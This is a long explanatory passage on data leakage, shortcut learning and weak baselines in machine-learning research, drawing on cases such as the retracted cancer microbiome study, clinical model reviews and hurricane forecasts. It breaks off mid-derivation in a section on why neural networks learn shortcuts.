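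*Nature* published the criticism in October 2019 as Mignan and Broccardo's *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*. Brendan Meade (2019), a co-author of the original paper, answered it in a one-page reply. According to the technology news site Synced (2019), the data scientist Rajiv Shah had earlier written that the original work lacked many hallmarks of careful predictive modelling, and the team behind it had questioned his knowledge of earthquakes.

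### Cancer and microbial DNA

In the cancer microbiome case, data processing appears to have added information about the labels to the inputs. *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (2020) reported that most major types of cancer have their own microbial signature. A team led by Gregory Poore and Rob Knight searched genetic data from tumours and blood for traces of bacteria and viruses. Most of the team's models for telling cancers apart were 95 to 100% accurate.

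In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) report two major errors. They became suspicious because many models relied on microbes that made no sense in a human body, including species known only from the sea or extreme environments.

One error was in how the DNA fragments were counted. The original team compared them with a database that lacked the human genome but contained thousands of unfinished bacterial genomes, some contaminated with human sequences, so they counted human fragments as bacterial. In bladder cancer samples, the published data had an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* fragments, and the recount found 36. Neither alarm is designed to catch this kind of error, because a wrong measurement does not necessarily favour one model over another or reveal the label.

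The other error was a leak introduced by normalisation, the step in which the original team adjusted the counts to remove differences between laboratories. This somehow gave samples of the same cancer distinctive values. Only one of the 17,625 samples contained any trace of the virus *Hepandensovirus*, yet after normalisation, 71 of the 79 samples of a rare adrenal cancer had the same value for it, 3.078874655. Only 77 samples of any other kind had a value that low. A single cut-off on this value would find 90% of the adrenal cancers and wrongly flag about 0.4% of the other samples, although none of the adrenal tumours contained the virus.

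Gihawi and colleagues then tested the whole method, starting from counts that contained no information about cancer. They selected 12,803 tumour samples and 66 microbes for which every original count was zero, replaced the zeros with the corresponding normalised values, and ran the original team's code on them. Across 32 cancer types, the models correctly identified a median of 94% of the cases and ruled out a median of 90% of the other samples. For 14 types, the AUC matched or exceeded the published one.

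Checking for a large gap between complex and simple models would have been less useful here, since a one-column rule could exploit the leak almost as well as a complex model. The investigation began with the names of the models' most important features, and simple rules and empty inputs then exposed the leak. Code review did not locate the faulty step. Gihawi and colleagues had the data from before and after normalisation but could not say exactly what had gone wrong, though they suspected that the procedure had used information about cancer type.

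Researchers dispute what the test with empty inputs shows. Austin and Korem argue that transformations can reasonably introduce values associated with a disease into columns that are mostly zero. Some transformations express each count relative to the rest of the sample, so a zero becomes a different number in each sample, and that number can carry real information about the other microbes. Salzberg, one of the critics, calls this a straw man in *Reply to Austin and Korem* (2025), because his team had never called the original analysis invalid for that reason alone. Austin and Korem's objection does show that a high score from columns of zeros needs an explanation before it counts as proof of leakage. It is less convincing for the adrenal cancers, because samples with different microbes would be unlikely to share one value to nine decimal places.

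*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024 with the agreement of all its authors. It had 610 citations by then, according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024). More than a dozen studies had used its data. In *Retraction Note*, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew one of these studies, on predicting survival and drug response, after an updated analysis failed to reproduce their results.

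The original group has defended its broader conclusion in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, citing validation in an independent group of patients and later work by other laboratories. A recount of 5,734 samples from 25 cancer types, *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, found that the earlier counts were often more than 1,000 times too high. Salzberg, who worked on the recount, told ecancer that the team had found no association with microbes for many types of cancer (*In extensive sequencing study, scientists find few links between cancer and microbiome*). This does not rule out links in some cancers, such as the established one between *Helicobacter pylori* and stomach cancer.

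### Student dropout

*When Administrative Networks Fail*, a study of engineering students, differs from the other cases because its author, Hugo Roger Paz, caught the leak before publication. Paz tested whether data on which students took the same courses would improve dropout predictions, using information from the first three semesters of 1,343 students at an Argentine university. Paz evaluated each model on students from entry years excluded from its training data. This grouped split was sound, but it could not protect against columns that contained the answer for every year.

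The perfect scores prompted Paz to examine how each feature was related to the outcome. One leaked column recorded whether students were still enrolled. None of the students listed as enrolled had dropped out, compared with 89.3% of the rest, so a rule based on this column alone would be right at least 89.3% of the time. The other leaked column recorded graduation. The study defined dropouts as students who had left without graduating, so the two columns together almost determined the label.

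This check of single columns was in effect a transparent baseline. A gap alarm might well have missed the leak, as it would have in Aaron Kaufman's paper. The leak also kept Paz from answering the original question, since no new feature can improve a perfect score. After the two columns were removed, adding the course-sharing data lowered the F1 score from 0.941 to 0.937.

The audit may have missed some leakage. The corrected model still had an AUC of 0.978, and its most important feature by a wide margin was the date of a student's last activity, followed by the date of last re-enrolment. Grade point average ranked sixteenth. The study limits all features to the first three semesters, and a date of last activity is legitimate within that limit. But if the university's system kept updating the field after that, the date would show when each student left. Running a baseline on that column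 alone and checking it for dates after the third semester would help to establish whether this happened.

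## How often is a large advantage due to leakage or shortcuts?

No published study appears to have taken a sample of large gaps and worked out what caused each one, so any answer has to be pieced together from partial evidence. The twelve civil war papers come closest, but they are too few to give a general rate. Surveys of leakage count faulty studies without recording how much better the complex models performed. Reviews that compare complex models with logistic regression record the gap but seldom establish its cause. Shortcuts are harder to count than leakage because exposing one usually takes new test data, whereas a reader can often spot a faulty split in a paper's methods section.

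### Counts of studies with leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan's project page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, lists papers that report leakage in published research. When they last updated the list, in May 2024, it had 41 papers from 30 fields, which together had found errors in 648 studies. Some of these papers also give the number of studies they checked.

| Field | Studies checked | Studies with errors | Errors listed |
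|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 171 | 156 (91%) | Illegitimate features, training on later data, related records on both sides of the split |
| Computer security | 30 | 22 (73%) | No separate test set, joint preprocessing, illegitimate features and others |
| Genomics | 41 | 23 (56%) | Choosing features on the full dataset |
| Neuropsychiatry | 100 | 53 (53%) | No separate test set, joint preprocessing |
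| Software engineering | 58 | 11 (19%) | Training on later data |
| Neuroimaging | 122 | 18 (15%) | Related records on both sides of the split |

Twenty of the 41 papers give both numbers. Together they cover 1,014 studies, 560 of which (55%) had errors. This percentage should not be taken as the rate for research in general, because the list includes only surveys that found errors. A survey that checked 50 studies and found no errors would be missing. Researchers are also more likely to survey a field when they already suspect a problem there.

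The total of 648, however, is almost certainly too low, because nobody has checked most published studies. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan call it a "vast underestimate". Most of the fields on the list are medical, and they suspect this is because medical researchers put a lot of effort into reviewing earlier work, since errors in medicine can be especially harmful. The total leaves out faulty studies in fields that nobody has reviewed.

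A random sample avoids the selection problem, at least within one field. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) covers research on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. Of an estimated 1,585 such studies published between 2019 and 2023, the auditors checked 101, nearly all drawn at random. Twenty-four did not test their models on unseen data, and the auditors could not tell whether another seven did.

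Kapoor and Narayanan count a missing test set as leakage. By that definition, at least 24% of the 101 papers that Destefanis and colleagues reviewed had leakage, with a 95% interval from about 16% to 33%. The true rate is probably higher, because the review checked whether each study used held-out data but not whether that data was properly separated from the training data. Only 19 of the papers linked to their code.

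### How much leakage adds to a gap

Roth measured the effect of different kinds of leakage by running a correct and a faulty version of the same analysis on up to 2,047 public datasets. Preprocessing the training and test data together, for example by rescaling every column using the full dataset, barely changed the AUC. Ten of the 41 entries on the Princeton list mention joint preprocessing of some kind. Many of those errors may have been harmless, although the civil war case shows that joint preprocessing can do great damage when it uses the outcome.

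Choosing a model by its test score inflated AUC more. When Roth tried ten model configurations and kept the one that scored best on the test set, AUC rose by 0.040 on average and increased in 92% of the datasets. The effect was larger in small samples, at 0.115 with 50 records compared with 0.039 with 10,000. A research team that tunes its new model this way but fits the logistic regression only once could accidentally create a gap of several points.

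Random seeds can produce a gap between two models even when a team treats both alike. A seed is the number that sets a model's random choices, and a random forest's results vary slightly with it. Reporting the best of ten seeds raised the forest's AUC by 0.016, and the best of a hundred by 0.026. Logistic regression's AUC did not change, because it reaches the same solution with every seed.

In Roth's experiment with duplicates, unrestricted decision trees gained 0.011 more than logistic regression at a 5% duplication rate and 0.064 more at 30%.

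On tables of ordinary size, these errors usually add a few hundredths to the AUC. They could plausibly explain a gap of 0.03, but a gap of 0.14, as in two of the civil war papers, suggests a stronger cause. None of Roth's experiments added a proxy feature, which can raise the AUC far more, though often for both models at once.

### Gaps in clinical prediction

Medicine has the best evidence on how the gap varies with study quality. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) collected 71 clinical studies from 2016 and 2017 that compared logistic regression with machine learning methods such as random forests and neural networks. The typical study had 1,250 patients and 19 predictors. Fifty-eight of them reported AUCs in enough detail to use, which gave 282 comparisons.

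The reviewers rated each comparison on five possible sources of bias: flawed or unclear validation, preselecting variables for only one model, treating continuous measurements such as age differently in the two models, using different predictors, and adjusting for rare outcomes in only one model. A comparison counted as low risk only if it was clearly free of all five.

They measured the gap on the logit scale:

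logit(AUC) = ln(AUC / (1 − AUC))

Because an AUC cannot exceed 1, this scale counts a gain of 0.03 as larger at 0.95 than at 0.60.

| Comparisons | Number | Machine learning's lead in logit(AUC) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 145 | 0.00 | −0.18 to 0.18 |
| High risk of bias | 137 | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.47 |

If logistic regression has an AUC of 0.75, a lead of 0.34 on the logit scale puts the other model at about 0.81, with an interval from 0.79 to 0.83. If logistic regression starts at 0.90, the same lead raises the AUC only to about 0.93. The low-risk average is zero, but its interval is wide enough to allow a rise from 0.75 to 0.78 or a fall to 0.71.

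Risk of bias is a much wider category than leakage, so the 0.34 does not isolate the effect of leakage. In 119 of the 137 high-risk comparisons, the reviewers had marked the validation as flawed or unclear. Of the 48 studies marked this way, 23 had a definite flaw. The other 25 were marked only because their methods were described too vaguely, most often without stating which data were used to tune the model's settings. The Princeton list counts all 48 as affected, so its total of 648 includes some cases that are only suspected.

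Some of the remaining items describe an unfair baseline. If researchers reduce age to "over 60" or "under 60" for the logistic regression but give the random forest the exact age, the random forest may perform better without any leakage because it has more information.

The review also cannot prove that bias caused the gap, because the high-risk and low-risk comparisons mostly come from different studies of different diseases. Bias did not always favour machine learning. In the 23 comparisons with more than 100 predictors, all at high risk of bias, the median difference in AUC was −0.005, slightly against machine learning.

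*Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* points out that two models with the same AUC are not necessarily equally useful. Most of the 71 studies did not report whether the predicted risks matched how often the outcome occurred.

### What newer reviews found

Later reviews mostly also find a small typical gap on clinical tables, but they make the link between bias and the gap less clear. *Comparing logistic regression and machine learning for obesity risk prediction* (2025) pooled 14 studies and found that machine learning led by 0.13 on the logit scale, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37. The average AUC was 0.75 for logistic regression and 0.76 for the best machine learning models. The interval includes both zero and Christodoulou's high-risk figure of 0.34, so the result is compatible with either. *Systematic evaluation of predictive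 models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, a review of stroke treatment, found a slightly higher mean AUC for regression models than for machine learning, 0.83 against 0.81. The machine learning scores varied much more, from 0.65 to 0.98.

The most informative of the newer reviews, *Machine learning to predict adverse perinatal outcomes* (Zhang, Daniel and colleagues, 2026), examined 90 studies that predicted premature birth, unusually small babies or stillbirth. Zhang and colleagues rated the evaluation in every study as at high risk of bias. Some models used information that nobody has at the time of prediction, such as the baby's birth weight or the method of delivery. Yet the best machine learning model typically had an AUC only 0.01 to 0.02 higher than the best logistic regression in the 48 papers that reported both. In the pooled studies of premature birth, the lead averaged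 0.03 but varied widely between studies.

Large advantages over logistic regression are not common in this field, even though many of its studies have a high risk of bias. One likely reason is that logistic regression can also use a leaked column such as birth weight.

A review of blocked heart arteries seems to contradict the others. Guo, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing machine learning models and traditional approaches*, pooled 12 studies with 89,143 patients and found that machine learning had an AUC 0.09 higher (0.05 to 0.13) than traditional approaches. The baselines explain much of the difference from the other reviews. The traditional approach was an existing risk score with fixed weights, such as the Framingham Risk Score, in 11 of the studies and the judgement of expert readers in the other. In two studies, the machine learning model was itself a logistic regression.

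A fixed score is transparent but not tuned to the patients in question, so a new model fitted to those patients has an advantage even if it is just as simple. The same review gives average AUCs of 0.78 for logistic regression, 0.81 for random forests and 0.82 for a popular form of boosted trees. These averages come from different sets of studies, but they suggest that a newly fitted logistic regression would have closed more than half of the 0.09 gap.

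Comparisons across studies can mislead in the same way. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) reports typical clinical AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80 for logistic regression and 0.83 to 0.87 for boosted trees. According to the paper, such figures cannot isolate the effect of the model because the disease, sample size, features and validation method also change. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak*, on a complication of stomach surgery, reports 0.846 for machine learning and 0.775 for regression, but the figures come from different studies, two for machine learning and four for regression.

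### Weak baselines as a rival explanation

In some fields, a poor baseline is a more common cause of large gaps than problems with the data. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) covers simulations of fluids such as air and water. Engineers normally solve the equations for these with numerical methods that mathematicians have refined for decades. Many researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the solutions faster. The baseline is a standard solver rather than a simple predictive model, but it has the same role in the comparison.

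McGreivy and Hakim set two conditions for a fair comparison between machine learning and a standard solver. The two methods must be equally accurate or take equally long, because a standard solver also runs much faster on a coarser grid. The standard solver must also be efficient for the problem. They found 82 articles that compared speed, and 76 claimed that machine learning outperformed the standard solver. Sixty of the 76 (79%) failed at least one condition, two were doubtful and 14 passed.

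The paper then repeated ten of the results with stronger baselines. In nine cases, the new baseline was at least a hundred times faster than the old one. In seven, it beat the neural network.

Very large claimed advantages were a warning sign. About 20 of the 76 articles reported that machine learning was at least a hundred times faster, and all of them had weak baselines. Among the 14 fair comparisons, those that gave a figure for the speed-up reported a factor of five or less. These figures are the closest we have to a count of what causes large gaps. However, McGreivy and Hakim checked only the baselines, so we can't tell from their survey how many of the studies also had leakage.

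The 82 articles also showed signs of selective reporting. Only four reported that machine learning did worse than the standard method. If researchers tend not to publish unfavorable results, large advantages will be more common in published studies than in all the studies researchers run, even without leakage or weak baselines.

### What a large gap implies

Bayes' rule can combine these pieces of evidence into the probability that a study with a large gap has leakage. Let L mean that the study has leakage and G that it shows a large gap:

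P(L | G) = P(G | L) P(L) / [P(G | L) P(L) + P(G | no L) P(no L)]

The rule needs three inputs: the share of studies with leakage, how often leaky studies show a large gap, and how often clean studies do. Nobody has measured all three for any field, so the numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose 30% of studies have leakage, which is close to the rate in the software audit if the unclear cases count as leakage. Suppose also that a large gap appears in 50% of leaky studies and 5% of clean ones. Out of 1,000 studies, 150 leaky ones and 35 clean ones would have a large gap, so the probability of leakage given a large gap would be 150/185, or 81%.

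Now suppose that complex models nearly always win, so that a large gap appears in 90% of leaky studies and 80% of clean ones. Then 270 leaky studies and 560 clean ones would have a large gap, and the probability that a study with a large gap is leaky would be 33%, barely above the original 30%.

| Share of studies with leakage | Gap in 50% of leaky and 5% of clean studies | Gap in 90% of leaky and 80% of clean studies |
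|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 11% |
| 30% | 81% | 33% |
| 55% | 92% | 58% |

The answer therefore depends heavily on the field. The middle column is a reasonable guess for routine clinical tabular data, where careful studies show little or no average advantage for complex models. The right-hand column fits tasks such as image recognition, where logistic regression on raw pixels has little chance of matching a complex model.

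Many tables fall between these extremes. *Squeezing Lemons with Hammers* (2024) compared logistic regression with more complex methods on 44 small datasets and found similar performance on 55%. It also cites a comparison on larger datasets, in which simple models matched or beat complex ones on only 31%. Complex models therefore often win legitimately, although these percentages do not show how often they win by a large margin.

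Leakage in a study with a large gap did not necessarily cause the gap, since the study might have shown a large gap anyway. If leaky studies would otherwise have had large gaps as often as clean ones, leakage accounts for the difference between the two groups' rates. With the first set of inputs, the rate is 50% among leaky studies and 45 points lower among clean ones, so leakage would cause about 73% of all large gaps. With the second set, the rate is 90% among leaky studies and only 10 points lower among clean ones, so leakage would cause about 4% of large gaps, even though a third of the studies with large gaps contain it.

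Weak baselines also lower the probability of leakage given a large gap, because they make large gaps more common among clean studies. Suppose 40% of clean studies have a weak baseline and half of those show a large gap as a result, while 5% of the other clean studies show one. The rate of large gaps among clean studies then rises from 5% to 23%. With the other inputs unchanged, the probability of leakage given a large gap falls from 81% to 48%. If the gap remains after the baseline is properly tuned, the probability returns to 81%, provided that leaky studies still show large gaps half the time. Tuning the baseline usually takes much less work than searching for a leak, so it makes sense to do it first.

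## When is a large advantage real?

A large gap between a model and a transparent baseline is weak evidence of leakage where sound studies also produce large gaps. How often they do depends on how well a simple model can predict from the inputs.

### Inputs that defeat simple models

Logistic regression gives each input one fixed weight. This works well for a column such as age, which means the same thing in every record, but poorly for a pixel, which may show an ear in one photograph and a wall in the next.

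A two-pixel image is enough to make a simple model fail. Suppose each pixel, x₁ and x₂, is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, and the label is "edge" if the two differ. Each pixel is white in half of the edge images and in half of the others, so neither is informative by itself. With enough data, logistic regression settles on a weight of zero for both and has an AUC of 0.5. Now add one new feature:

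z = (x₁ − x₂)²

This equals 1 when there is an edge and 0 when there is not, so logistic regression on z classifies every case correctly. Real photographs contain too many such combinations for anyone to list in advance, but a neural network can learn them from examples.

Other raw inputs have the same problem. If recordings of a steady tone start at random points in the sound wave, any single sample is positive as often as negative, whatever the pitch. A model that uses only word counts can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". A short DNA pattern can have the same function at many positions, but a model with a separate weight for each position has to learn every placement separately.

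Whether a large gap is surprising depends on the task as well as the input. Word counts are often enough to tell sports news from financial news, so a huge gap there would be surprising. A network flexible enough to find edges in raw images can also find hidden cues, such as the marks on an X-ray that identify the hospital, so a large gap on raw images is not in itself a reason for suspicion or confidence.

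### Why simple models often do well on tables

In a table of patient records, people have already found many of the useful features. A blood pressure reading, for example, summarizes a complicated physical process in a number that doctors chose because it is related to disease.

Wolfrath and colleagues re-analysed a model that predicted the results of COVID-19 tests from seven yes-or-no facts, such as whether the patient had a fever. Seven such facts allow only 2⁷ = 128 kinds of patient, and the training set had about 50,000 records, an average of about 390 per kind. However complex a model is, it can only assign one probability to each kind. The published model, an ensemble of boosted trees, had an AUC of 0.90, with no baseline. When the team rebuilt it and compared it with logistic regression, logistic regression was slightly more accurate and the trees had a slightly higher AUC.

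The result was similar on a more detailed dataset of patients who had surgery for stomach cancer, with 26 variables per patient. A published ensemble predicted death within 90 days with an AUC of 0.77, and logistic regression reached 0.75.

Noise also brings models closer together. Suppose a random fraction q of yes-or-no labels is flipped. A model is then marked wrong if it was wrong and the label stayed the same, or if it was right and the label flipped:

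error with noise = q + (1 − 2q) × error without noise

Randomly flipping a fraction q of binary labels multiplies the accuracy gap between any two models by 1 − 2q. If 30% of labels flip, a 10-point gap becomes 4 points. Noise in real outcomes is less uniform, but whether someone loses a job or falls ill next year depends partly on events that aren't in the data.

Cynthia Rudin, Lesia Semenova and colleagues have developed a broader argument about noisy tables. They study the Rashomon set, which contains every model in a family F whose loss L is within a small margin ε of the best model, f*:

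R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

They argue that noisy outcomes tend to make this set large, and that a large set is likely to include a simple model. If so, a black box that easily beats every simple model on a noisy tabular dataset is an exception that needs explaining.

The last step of the argument depends on simple models being well spread through the family, and in the two-pixel example they are not. With 30% of the labels flipped, the edge rule is still right 70% of the time and logistic regression on the pixels 50%, so noise has only reduced the gap from 50 points to 20. Complex models can also have a larger advantage on larger tables, as the comparisons in *Squeezing Lemons with Hammers* suggest.

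### A baseline for hurricanes

Hurricane forecasting is a good test of whether a large advantage is real, because forecasters have used simple baselines for decades and can soon check every forecast against what happened. Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts each storm's position and maximum wind speed up to five days ahead. After the season, it compares the forecasts with the "best track", its final record of where each storm went and how strong it was.

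Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, describe the baseline for position, a statistical model called CLIPER5. The name is short for "climatology and persistence". The model uses the typical behaviour of past storms and facts about the present one, such as its current motion, but no information about the current state of the atmosphere. The NHC treats its accuracy as "no skill" and scores other forecasts by how much they reduce its error:

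skill = 100 × (e_b − e_f) / e_b

Here e_b is the baseline's average error and e_f is the forecast's. A similar model, Decay-SHIFOR5, is the baseline for wind speed.

These baselines help separate a forecaster's ability from the difficulty of the season. In the Atlantic in 2025, the NHC's five-day wind speed forecasts had an average error of 20.4 knots, 50% higher than over the previous five years. The baseline's error rose by 90%, so the NHC's skill increased from 32% to 46%. CLIPER5 is a rougher guide to difficulty at long range. From 1990 to 2009, its yearly errors explained 67% of the variation in the official position errors at 24 hours, but only 23% at five days.

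The NHC also keeps hindsight out of its baseline. For current forecasts, it starts CLIPER5 from the estimates available at the time rather than from the best track, which analysts prepare after the storm. Starting from the best track substantially lowers CLIPER5's errors, which would make a forecast's real advantage over the baseline look smaller.

The table gives average position errors in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 km) for the 2025 Atlantic season. It leaves out the first two storms, for which Google DeepMind's model was not yet available. Within each column, all the forecasts cover the same cases.

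| Forecast | 24 hours | 72 hours | 120 hours | Skill at 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPER5 | 88.8 | 293.5 | 428.8 | 0% |
| US physics model (GFS) | 46.0 | 128.6 | 362.3 | 56% |
| European physics model | 37.8 | 102.7 | 174.5 | 65% |
| NHC official forecast | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 | 72% |
| Google DeepMind | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 | 77% |

At 72 hours, DeepMind's model had an error 227 miles smaller than that of the baseline, CLIPER5. Most of that gap is easy to explain, because winds steer hurricanes and CLIPER5 has no weather data. The European physics model, which solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere, beat CLIPER5 by 191 miles, or 84% of DeepMind's advantage. It does not learn from past storm tracks, so a leak in a training set could not have produced its advantage.

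Complex models do not always beat these baselines. In 24-hour forecasts, the European physics model's average wind speed error was 14.8 knots, compared with 13.7 for Decay-SHIFOR5. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the European AI model was also worse than simple climatology at forecasting wind speed that season, although it did very well on storm tracks.

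### DeepMind's lead over physics models

DeepMind's lead over the physics models is harder to explain than its lead over CLIPER5. The physics models also start from the current state of the atmosphere, and scientists have refined them for decades. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepMind's model with the main European ensemble, a set of physics simulations with slightly different starting conditions. It measured how far ahead each could forecast before its average position error reached 300 km. The European ensemble gained about 22 hours between 2005–2014 and 2015–2024. On storms from 2023 and 2024, DeepMind's model was 27 hours ahead of the ensemble.

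One new model had thus added more than a decade's worth of progress, an improbable lead that should set off a gap alarm. The physics ensemble is far too complex to be a transparent baseline, but it serves the same purpose here because its performance is well established.

The neural network takes two recent global weather states and predicts the weather six hours later, then feeds its predictions back in to forecast up to 15 days ahead. It also predicts each storm's position, wind speed and size. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the company trained the network on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and records of almost 5,000 storms.

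Records of the same storm six hours apart are nearly identical, so a random split of these data would have been badly flawed. The team split by time instead. For each test year, they retrained the model on data up to the end of the previous year, according to a passage from the first draft that a referee quotes in the *Peer Review File* (2026).

The team also tried to be fair to the other models. Forecasters usually get the European ensemble's output after a 12-hour delay, but the team assumed a six-hour delay, the same as for DeepMind's model. The raw wind speeds from GenCast, an earlier AI model, were far too low, so the team instead estimated its winds from the pressure at the storm's centre, using an established formula that they tuned for the purpose.

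Even a careful test on past storms leaves some doubt. Developers know what happened and may unintentionally keep the design choices that suit those storms. The historical tests also started the storm-tracking software from best-track records, which are not available in real time.

### What future storms rule out

DeepMind began publishing live storm forecasts on 12 June 2025. Publishing a forecast before the event rules out most kinds of leakage. The training data cannot include a storm that has not formed. Nobody can use its track to select features, fill in missing values or tune settings, and no input column can record where it will make landfall.

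This protection covers only the forecasts the team published. On 25 September 2025, the team upgraded the software that extracts storms from the network's output, which greatly improved the estimates of storm size. They then scored the 2025 season three ways: with the old software throughout, with the new software throughout, and with whichever version was running at the time. Only the third is a fully live test, because the team had already seen part of the season when they released the upgrade.

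The NHC's 2025 comparison also used forecasts available to its staff at the time. DeepMind's model had the lowest position error in the Atlantic from 12 to 96 hours, but did slightly worse than the official forecast at five days. In the eastern North Pacific, its error at 72 hours was 45.3 miles, compared with 52.6 for the official forecast and 230.9 for CLIPER5.

A large advantage could still be due to luck, because a season has few storms. The 103 Atlantic forecasts at 72 hours came from at most 11 storms. If we assume, for illustration, that errors within a storm have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for effective sample size shows that these forecasts are equivalent to about 20 independent ones. In their tests on past storms, Alet and colleagues accounted for this correlation by resampling whole storms rather than single forecasts when they calculated statistical significance.

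A second season is stronger evidence, because a model that did best through luck would probably do worse the next year. Lowry reports that through 6 September 2026, DeepMind's model again had the lowest position errors across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. At five days, it beat the official forecast by as much as 30%. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October the model correctly predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first pointed to Louisiana. A single storm adds little to two seasons of averages, though.

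Some of the people who scored the forecasts were not independent of the project. John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez, who worked on the NHC's report, and James Franklin, who supplied the 2026 figures, are co-authors of DeepMind's paper. But the forecasts are public, so others can check them. One of the paper's referees, who had already evaluated the live forecasts in separate research, wrote that live forecasting is much harder than standard machine learning tests, and that the model still predicted wind speed and sudden strengthening better than existing models.

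Testing on future data does not prevent every unfair comparison. The same referee objected to scoring storms only when all the models had made a prediction. A model that made no predictions for difficult cases could still score well on the rest, so the referee also asked for each model's hit rate.

### Where the lead comes from

A live test can show that a model forecasts well without explaining why. Part of DeepMind's lead over single physics simulations comes from averaging, because the errors of individual simulations partly cancel out. In the 2025 Atlantic results, GFS, a single simulation, had an error of 128.6 miles at 72 hours, while the average of the related US ensemble had an error of 100.4 miles. Averaging may therefore explain about 28 miles of the 62-mile difference in error between GFS and DeepMind's model.

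For storm tracks, much of the remaining advantage seems to come from better forecasts of the surrounding weather. When DeepMind's team ran a conventional storm-tracking program on only the network's predicted weather maps, the program's position errors were close to those of the network's direct predictions of storm position. The information about a storm's path is therefore in maps of pressure, wind and temperature that a meteorologist can inspect.

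The network's accuracy on wind speed is more puzzling. Regional physics models simulate a hurricane's core on a grid as fine as 2 km because the storm strengthens or weakens there. Google DeepMind's network uses a grid of about 28 km, which is too coarse to represent the core in detail. The company calls the network's accuracy at this resolution an open research question. One referee insisted that the network infers the storm's strength from the surrounding weather without simulating the core at all. The team agreed and changed "simulate" to "infer" in the paper.

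Work at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) suggests that other AI models also contain much of this information. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, from ECMWF, describes a second model that learns the errors of ECMWF's existing AI forecast. The second model uses only information already in that forecast, such as the storm's predicted track and the surrounding temperature and humidity. According to Lowry, the correction cut the wind speed error to a third in tests on 2025 storms. ECMWF reports that this made the forecast comparable to leading systems.

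DeepMind's advantage over the uncorrected European AI model was therefore real but easy to reduce. Most of the gap in wind speed came from the European model's systematic underestimate, which a fairly simple addition could fix. The correction has not yet been shown to work on live storms.

### Tests for other fields

Few fields get new outcomes as quickly as weather forecasting, but researchers elsewhere can use several tests to check whether a gap is real.

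| Test | Problems it can reveal | Problems it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New records from the same source | Duplicates, or tuning on the test set | Proxy features and cues that the source still produces |
| Records from new sites | Cues tied to one hospital, scanner or region | Faults shared by all sites, such as a column that staff everywhere fill in late |
| Forecasts recorded before the outcome | Inputs that depend on the answer | Shortcuts that remain valid at the same site |
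| Adding a named feature to the baseline | A weak baseline, or a proxy that only the black box could use | Signals that nobody has yet described |

Wolfrath and colleagues found that their neural network's slight lead over logistic regression disappeared on patients from new sites. They had trained the network to detect heart disease in patients from Cleveland, where both models were close to 90% accurate. At the other sites, the network's accuracy fell to 70% and logistic regression's to 74%. Because both models got worse, the sites probably differed in ways that affected any model. The network still correctly cleared more of the healthy patients (79%, against 64% for logistic regression), but it found fewer of those with heart disease (65%, against 81%).

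A 2019 competition to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, had a similar result on a larger scale. The organisers released the records of 40,336 patients from two hospitals and withheld 24,819 from a third. The winning team's model had an AUC of 0.868 in cross-validation on the released data. At the third hospital, the top five teams all scored below zero on the organisers' measure of clinical usefulness. Wolfrath and colleagues suggest that simpler models would have been more consistent, but they could not test this because the third hospital's data were never made public.

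A failure at a new site does not prove leakage, because the patients may differ or doctors may record the same condition in different ways. A local pattern may even be useful to a hospital that wants a model only for its own patients, if the pattern is available in time and stays stable. But the failure does show that the advantage does not hold in hospitals generally.

Tests on future outcomes are harder to interpret in medicine than in weather forecasting, because a medical prediction can affect what happens to the patient. A doctor who sees a high predicted risk may treat the patient and prevent the outcome, so a correct warning looks like a false alarm. Researchers can avoid this by recording the predictions but hiding them from staff until the outcomes are known.

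The remaining test is to look for the signal itself. Researchers suggest a feature that might explain the black box's lead, add it to the baseline and calculate how much of the gap it closes:

share recovered = [score(baseline + feature) − score(baseline)] / [score(black box) − score(baseline)]

In the two-pixel example, adding the squared difference recovers the whole gap, and in the aftershock study a different measure of stress did the same. Recovering a large share of the gap does not by itself show that the signal is legitimate, because adding a list of blood-pressure drugs to a simple model of hypertension might also do so. But once the feature is named, a specialist can judge whether it would be available at prediction time and whether it should be related to the outcome.

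## Why do powerful models learn shortcuts, and when does a simple model reveal them?

A neural network learns by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the labels. The loss does not depend on how the model reached those predictions. If the scanner that took an X-ray predicts the diagnosis as accurately as the state of the lungs does, a model that detects the scanner has the same loss as one that examines the lungs.

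### Why easily extracted cues come first

Suppose a logistic regression has two inputs, and every training label y is +1 or −1. The shortcut is x₁ = 3y and the intended cue is x₂ = y. Either one gives the answer perfectly, but the shortcut is three times as strong in the input. Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts here with both weights at zero and changes each weight at every step in proportion to

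Δwᵢ ∝ y · xᵢ · (1 − p)

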